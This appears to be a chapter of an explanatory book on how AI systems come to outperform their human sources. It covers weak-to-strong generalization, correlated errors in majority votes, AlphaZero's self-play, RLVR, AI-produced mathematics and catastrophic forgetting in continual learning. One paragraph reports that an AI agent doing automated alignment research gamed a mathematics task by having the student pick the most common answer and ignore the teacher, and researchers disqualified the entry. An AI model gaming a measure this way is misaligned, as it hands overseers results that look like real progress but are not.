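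The students did copy some of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data a student would imitate its teacher perfectly and do no better than it, which agrees with the result about exact imitators. Larger students copied fewer errors, apparently because the teacher's mistakes were hard for them to learn from limited examples.

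Theorists have since examined this explanation. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews earlier theory, including results in which the student gains more when it fits the teacher's labels less closely. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student doesn't have to be a stronger type of model. It has too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly, and this can be enough to keep it from copying some of the teacher's errors. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that in one simplified kind of network the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions in the same analysis, the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

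The basic effect has held up in later experiments. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, found it on all 21 sets of questions that were hard enough to show a difference. Most of the group's attempts to strengthen the effect failed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found larger gains where the teacher and the student tended to make different mistakes, which suggests the student combines the teacher's knowledge with its own.

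The largest reported improvement came from methods that AI agents devised. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a task about chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem for another five days and recovered 97 percent. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94 percent on a mathematics task and 47 percent on a coding task. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

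This is a small test of whether AI systems are limited by their creators' skill at building AI. On this one task, the agents developed better training methods than two researchers did in a week, though the researchers had chosen the problem and the measure of success. The agents also needed supervision. One found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it set the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers disqualified that entry.

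A student that outperforms its teacher has not necessarily outperformed everyone it learned from. The large models in these experiments were pretrained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it by people who were better at the tasks than the small model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results look too good, since a future system with superhuman abilities would not have been trained on examples of superhuman work. The experiments therefore show that a rater's mistakes need not limit a model that has learned better from other sources, but not that the model can outperform all of those sources together.

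### Mistakes that the sources share

A vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of questions on which the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If one question in ten is of that kind, a million voters will still get one in ten wrong.

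Shared errors also reduce the value of each extra vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies repeated attempts by language models at competition mathematics, uses a standard formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), to convert N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Here ρ measures how strongly the errors are correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than about 3.3.

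Studies in which language models are the voters show how large this loss can be. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that each judged about 82 percent of cases correctly. A majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right 83 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them.

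The three mechanisms of transcendence are not all affected equally. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them. Selection, or choosing which model to trust on each question, could therefore have gained far more than voting, but only with some sign of which model to choose. Training data provides such a sign when most of the writing on a subject comes from people who know it.

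These voters were language models, which learn from much of the same text, so they may share more errors than people do. But people also share textbooks, teachers and fashions. Most European doctors of the eighteenth century recommended bleeding patients who had a fever. A model trained on their casebooks would recommend it too, and at a low temperature it would do so more consistently than the doctors did. The casebooks would contain few or no dissenting specialists for it to select, and no evidence that the dissenters were right. To find the error, someone would have to bleed some patients and not others, then compare how many recovered in each group. A program that learns chess by playing against itself gets this kind of check from the result of every game.

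## How do systems that learn by trial and error get past human knowledge?

The best Go programs at first learned by imitating people, but later ones learned entirely from their own games. AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, started with records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and became stronger still. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, programs had to learn Go from games because nobody had managed to write down good rules for judging a position.

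### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind then made the method general enough to play chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well, and called the new program AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns:

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
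2. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has seldom tried. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a second set of probabilities, π.
3. The program picks its move using π. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules of the game then give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
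4. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the loop repeats.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The search follows 100 continuations. The second move keeps leading to good positions, so it gets 70 of them, while the first gets 20 and the third gets 10. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 20, 70 and 10 percent. Suppose the network also predicted a slight advantage, v = 0.1, for the player to move, who went on to lose. A loss counts as −1, so the squared error is (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21, and training lowers the prediction for that position and similar ones.

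Both corrections come from minimising one quantity:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large.

The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which usually chooses better moves than the network does because it checks where each move leads. An exact imitator can't outperform its best source, but here the source improves too. Once the network has learned to choose as well as the search did, a new search that starts from the network's better guesses will choose better again.

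At first the network's weights are random, so the search can barely tell good moves from bad. Reliable information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine who has won. The network learns to predict the result from positions just before checkmate, the search uses those predictions to judge positions a few moves earlier, and the predictions gradually become accurate for positions closer to the opening.

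AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, Elmo at shogi after less than two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight hours. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against a strong program in each of chess, shogi and Go.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
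| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero's training used more computation than the short training times suggest, because 5,000 specialised chips were producing practice games at once. Stockfish was limited to one minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for stored positions, and different limits might have changed AlphaZero's winning margin. But Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so AlphaZero had gone well past human play whatever the margin. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that AlphaZero was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

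People gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, which it needs to find legal moves, explore continuations and score finished games. They also chose the type of network, the search procedure and the reward. They didn't tell it what makes a position good, and unlike Samuel's checkers program, it formed its own features.

AlphaZero rediscovered some of what people already knew about chess. During training it found, and often played, the twelve openings people play most. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. So people had understood a good deal of chess correctly, and AlphaZero's advantage had to come from something other than these shared ideas.

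### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

That advantage could come mostly from calculation, as Chinook's did in checkers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the network also contained ideas that the best human players lacked and could learn.

They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers, c. Multiplying c with z, the activity that a position produces, measures how much of the concept the position contains. To find a concept, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with continuations that it rejected. They then computed the simplest c for which c·z was at least as high at every step of the preferred continuation as at the same step of the rejected ones. This c represents something that the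 preferred plan increases. Reversing the comparison finds things that the plan avoids.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already known. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move less than 20 percent of the time, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Out of every thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both tests.

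Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. Each tried puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the continuations and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, and the one who gained most went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

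In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the black king, so a few moves later AlphaZero could profitably give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. That sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining the two in this position went against their usual principles. One grandmaster described another of AlphaZero's ideas as useful but "not natural".

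The evidence that the players learned from AlphaZero is modest, because no comparable group took both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for more unusual moves. There is stronger evidence that AlphaZero's play reflected knowledge the players lacked, since some of the best players in the world missed 39 of the first 52 puzzles. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero is a much stronger player than they are.

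### From games to proofs and programs

A chess program can simulate any sequence of moves exactly, and the rules determine who won. Few kinds of work are like that. A doctor can't try a hundred treatments on the same patient and go back to the start each time. Mathematics comes closer, because people can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A system can attempt a proof and earn a reward if Lean accepts it.

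Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), learns by trial and error. According to Nature Asia (2025), it practised on 80 million mathematical statements that software had translated into formal language. David Silver and Richard Sutton write that it began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about a hundred million more. By that count, people wrote roughly one in a thousand of the proofs it learned from.

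In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind (2024) equated this score with a silver medal. A year later, an unreleased OpenAI language model solved five of the six in ordinary written mathematics, without the proof-checking language Lean. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes it as a general-purpose model trained partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI ran the test itself, though three former medallists graded the answers. Neither result went beyond what people could do, since the people who set Olympiad problems know the solutions.

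AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found something new. Language models suggest changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. This trial and error improves the program but not the language models, whose weights stay the same. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the four-by-four case to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas.

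In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to reinforcement learning itself. Researchers normally write the rule that turns a system's experience into changes to its weights. Oh's team instead used a second network to determine those changes, and trained that network based on how well a population of agents learned. The resulting rule outperformed every published rule on a standard set of Atari video games, and beat several leading ones on tests that had not been used to discover it.

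This rule, like the training methods that the Claude agents devised, is evidence against the claim that AI systems are limited by their creators' skill at building AI. However, the experts still designed the search, chose the games it practised on and decided what counted as learning well.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make them more reliable?

Developers of language models use a simpler version of trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes many answers to a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the correct ones more likely. AlphaZero's network learned from a search that looked further ahead than the network could on its own. In RLVR the model usually learns only from its own attempts, so it is less clear how it could learn to do anything it couldn't already do.

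Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it doesn't. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt (its pass@1), the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (its pass@256) is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent. An ability that seems absent in a single attempt can therefore be very likely to appear at least once in 256.

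Suppose a base model (the model before RLVR) solves one problem 30 percent of the time and a harder one 1 percent of the time. After RLVR, the model solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts allowed | Average success before RLVR | Average success after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model does much better than its base model when each gets one attempt, but much worse when each gets 256. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in several families of models, with several training algorithms, on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They also found that the base models sometimes produced the same reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that RLVR draws on the base model's abilities and is limited by them, but that distillation, in which a model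 learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new reasoning.

A high pass@256 doesn't always reflect ability. In a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has about a 23 percent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. A correct answer among the 256 is also of little use if the user can't tell which one it is. But with a checker such as Lean, the program can discard the wrong answers by itself.

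*ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, replied that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. It reported that a small model trained for much longer, and on a wider range of tasks, solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps explain both sides' findings. During training, a model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others that it could solve before. The total number of problems it could solve could therefore fall even as it learned to solve new ones. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the result of a second experiment, in which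 training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a paper from February 2026, offers an explanation of how a model that learns only from its successes can learn to do something it has never done, and it makes the dispute look less fundamental. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will complete a 30-step solution about twice in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, it will solve the long problem about 21 percent of the time. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of its reach, although it has only become more reliable at steps it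 could already take.

The shorter problems are necessary because if every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt earns the same reward, and training has no successful attempts to make more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this with a curriculum, which orders the training so that hard problems come within reach.

Researchers have also looked for changes inside the networks, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two findings are compatible because the second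 concerns a much narrower set of representations.

So Yue and colleagues were probably right about much of the training they examined, but wrong if their conclusion is taken as a permanent limit on the method. The base model still matters a great deal, because it determines which steps the model can take at all, and those steps come largely from human writing. But a model can combine thousands of these steps, with a checker to reject the mistakes, and open problems in mathematics are the best place to find out how far that can take it.

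### Open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, shows how quickly models have improved. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 percent of the benchmark's hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in many of the original problems and the second score is on a corrected set. The Decoder notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark. Epoch now considers the tier saturated, but the people who set its problems already knew the answers.

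Claims about unsolved problems need more care. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, had marked them open because he didn't know of a solution.

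In May 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. He had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof has already led to further results, which is some evidence that others have examined it. The announcement also describes ten later advances, again by OpenAI's own account. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have claimed progress in mathematics too.

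OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 has had far more scrutiny. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system gave the answer yes and described a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem together, and another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean.

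Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions and the theorem are the ones they intended.

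How much the system owed to people is harder to establish. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related equations, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI says it began the effort after hearing rumours that the two had solved a related problem. Mathematicians had also widely expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the famous prize problems to be solved. People therefore supplied valuable knowledge about which problem was ready to be solved. But no person had published a solution, so the result is strong evidence that language models can solve a major open problem. It doesn't show that they could have done so without recent human work, but the same is true of most human proofs.

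Mathematicians have also learned very little from the proof so far. It is 166 pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas only because researchers had first selected ones that could be taught, and Lean doesn't check whether people can learn from a proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These figures don't give a success rate, since one problem may lead to several manuscripts and OpenAI left out results it thought minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the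 company to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

About 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the others, and few people are qualified to read each one. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, with serious errors in some. That seems reasonable but is still a guess, and the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the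 findings.

Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because a few are very specialised or go against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, people's role in choosing problems has begun to shrink too, at least in a field where a model can generate its own questions and a computer can check many of the answers.

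OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first extends the Kakeya conjecture, which is about the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle, from three dimensions to any number. The second is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. OpenAI has released the model's output for both, so experts can examine them. The third concerns the Yang–Mills problem, which is whether a theory that physicists rely on has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and according to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct.

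## What is continual learning, and how well can current systems do it?

A language model that has learned to prove theorems by trial and error stops learning when its developers release it, because they freeze its weights. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that experts must collect data and retrain a deployed model to adapt it to new conditions.

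Developers have good reasons to freeze the weights. They test a model before releasing it, and the results are less reliable if the model changes afterward. Many people also share one copy, so anything it learned from one conversation would affect everyone else. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, hostile users could easily teach a model like this to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Developers would also face the technical problem of adding new knowledge to a network without damaging the old.

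### Notes, retraining and learning during use

People use the term "continual learning" for several different arrangements. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI systems on office work, gives a formula that covers them all:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the system stores outside the weights, and e for its latest experience. U is the procedure that turns the experience into changes, and n counts the updates.

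In most current products, only s changes. Claude seems to remember a user because software saves information from earlier chats in a database and puts the relevant parts into the model's input, where the model uses them through in-context learning. This method is inexpensive, and a person can read a note and delete it if it is wrong. But the model can use only what fits into its input. According to Transformer, the largest inputs hold one to two million tokens (words or parts of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

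Periodic retraining changes θ, but in batches that the developers control. The code editor Cursor does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Richard Sutton, says that, as he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users, then makes one update from all of it. Cursor reported in 2025 that a version of Tab trained on users' reactions made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Javed objects that a programmer who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's preferences.

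The third arrangement is the closest to how people learn. The system changes its own weights as it works, from a single stream of experience, and keeps the changes. This is much harder than saving notes, and for many purposes it is unnecessary. Notes are enough for an assistant in a law firm to remember how a client wants dates written, but not to learn a skill that nobody can put into words, such as sensing which contracts will cause trouble.

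### How new learning overwrites old

Suppose a model has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. The weights (1, 1) solve it, since 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 3, but the model outputs 1. Training on B raises w₁ but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ is multiplied by zero and so has no effect on the error. Training ends at (3, 1), which solves B, but the model now outputs 4 on task A instead of 2.

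The model could have done both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give 2 on A and 3 on B. But nothing in the data for B caused training to lower w₂. Researchers have known about this loss of earlier abilities, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. It is a serious problem in large networks because each weight contributes to many abilities, so a change that helps one may harm others.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same thing in simulated parking. The agents practised four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each. When they moved from perpendicular to diagonal parking, the agents using two of the three learning algorithms lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking.

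Language models forget in less obvious ways. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a model with two billion weights learned successive families of instructions for managing computing resources. Without protection against forgetting, it began to omit standard clauses from the earlier kinds of instruction and invent names for settings. Using a larger model may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from deployed use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

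### Remedies for forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old data with the new. In the two-weight model, training can alternate between the tasks, each time changing the weights just enough to correct the current answer. Starting from (3, 1), training on task A lowers both weights by 1, giving (2, 0). Training on task B then raises w₁ back to 3, giving (3, 0), and training on A again gives (2.5, −0.5). Each round halves the remaining distance to (3, −1).

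The third algorithm in the parking experiment kept its old skill for longer because it used replay. It learned from a store of its last million steps, and the skill lasted as long as the store held enough steps from perpendicular parking.

Systems vary a good deal in how much old data they need. *Frozen in Time* (2026) trained a physics model first on simulated flow around a cylinder and then on measurements of real flow. When simulations made up one percent of the data in the second stage, the model recovered more than 65 percent of the performance it would otherwise have lost on them. Replay was less efficient in *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), where networks predicted the airflow around cars. Compared with no replay, replaying a tenth of the old cases cut errors on the old task by 16 to 21 percent, and replaying all of them cut them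 by 36 to 42 percent.

Replay takes storage and extra computation. It may also be impossible if the old data is private, or if there is too much of it to store, as can happen with data from factory machines.

Another remedy needs no old data once the first task is over. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), makes it costly to change the weights that mattered for an earlier task. Training on task B minimises

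L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

The first term is the error on task B. In the second, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions on task A depend on that weight. The developer sets λ, which determines how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

In the two-weight model both inputs in task A are 1, so both weights have an importance of 1. If λ = 1 and the error on B is half the squared difference from the right answer, training minimises

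½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (2, 1). The model then answers 3 on A and 2 on B, so it is wrong on both. Raising λ reduces the error on A but increases it on B, and lowering λ does the reverse. No value of λ leads to (3, −1), because the formula penalizes changes to each weight separately, while task A only requires the two weights to add up to 2. Penalizing changes to their sum would lead to the right answer. But in a model with a billion weights, a method that tracked every pair would have to store about 10¹⁸ numbers.

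Elastic weight consolidation stores only two extra numbers per weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used it to train one network on ten Atari games in a changing order. The network learned to play several of them without losing its earlier skill, but it scored lower than a separate network for each game would have.

A developer can also leave the old weights unchanged and store the new knowledge separately. The most popular method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains two thin grids of numbers, called an adapter, and adds their product to a frozen grid of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 frozen grid has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter made of a 4,096 by 8 grid and an 8 by 4,096 grid has 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The adapter therefore takes few resources to train and store, and the developer can remove it to get the original model back.

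In the two-weight model, an adapter for task B would add (2, 0) to the weights and switch off for task A.

| Method | Weights | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on B | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Training on B alone | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Replay of A | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Adapter for B | (1, 1) on A, (3, 1) on B | 2 | 3 |

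The adapter does as well as replay here, but only because something tells the system which task it is facing. Real requests often don't include that information, and when each task has its own adapter, practice on one task doesn't help with another. A single adapter shared across all new learning can forget too, as it did in the experiment on computing resources. Transformer adds that LoRA works for small updates but can't handle large changes in skill.

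### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) by training networks on thousands of tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures, and the researchers then tested it on new pictures of the same two kinds. They tested it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones didn't lower its score.

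With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. In another experiment, a larger network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time. By the end it was about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by trial and error also got worse after long training, even when its surroundings stayed the same.

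Part of the explanation is that units in the networks stopped working. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If training pushes the total below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change to its weights then makes no difference to the error, so training leaves them unchanged and the unit keeps outputting zero. The networks' weights also grew large, and their remaining units responded in increasingly similar ways.

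Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, measures how much each unit contributes to the network's output. At regular intervals, it replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero so that they don't disturb the output, and the method protects the new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn. Penalising large weights also helped, especially when the researchers added a little random noise. The main drawbacks of continual backpropagation are some extra record-keeping and the risk of discarding a unit that an old task would need again.

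These networks were tiny compared with language models, and their tasks changed far more abruptly than most people's work does. Later research has also qualified the remedy. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2025) found that replacing individual weights works better than replacing whole units in networks that use layer normalisation, as most language models do.

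Sutton, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, now says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" as well. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he proposes giving every weight its own step size, which controls how fast that weight changes, and having the network learn these step sizes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would leave most weights almost unchanged. He would combine this with a steady supply of new random units.

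The two-weight model suggests why he wants both separate step sizes and new random units. Changing the step sizes alone can't make the model answer both tasks correctly, because training on task B never changes w₂, and a small step for w₁ only makes the model learn B more slowly. But suppose one of the new random units outputs x₁ − x₂ when the difference is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs 0 on task A and 1 on task B. If its weight quickly rises to 2 while the old weights barely move, the model answers both tasks correctly. A large network would need many such units to arise by chance.

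Sutton and Javed gave no results for language models in the interview. Javed said that developers couldn't simply apply these algorithms to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning. Anyone who wanted to try the method at full scale would therefore have to pay to train a new model.

### Newer methods for language models

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that lets a model write its own training data. Given a passage of text, the model writes several sets of notes on what follows from it. SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each set, using a small weight update. The updated copies then answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of notes that led to correct answers.

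Before any update, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5 percent, while training on notes it had learned to write raised it to 47.0 percent. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a slightly lower score of 46.3 percent. So the way new information is written can matter more than whether the model has been trained on it. But testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, and the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

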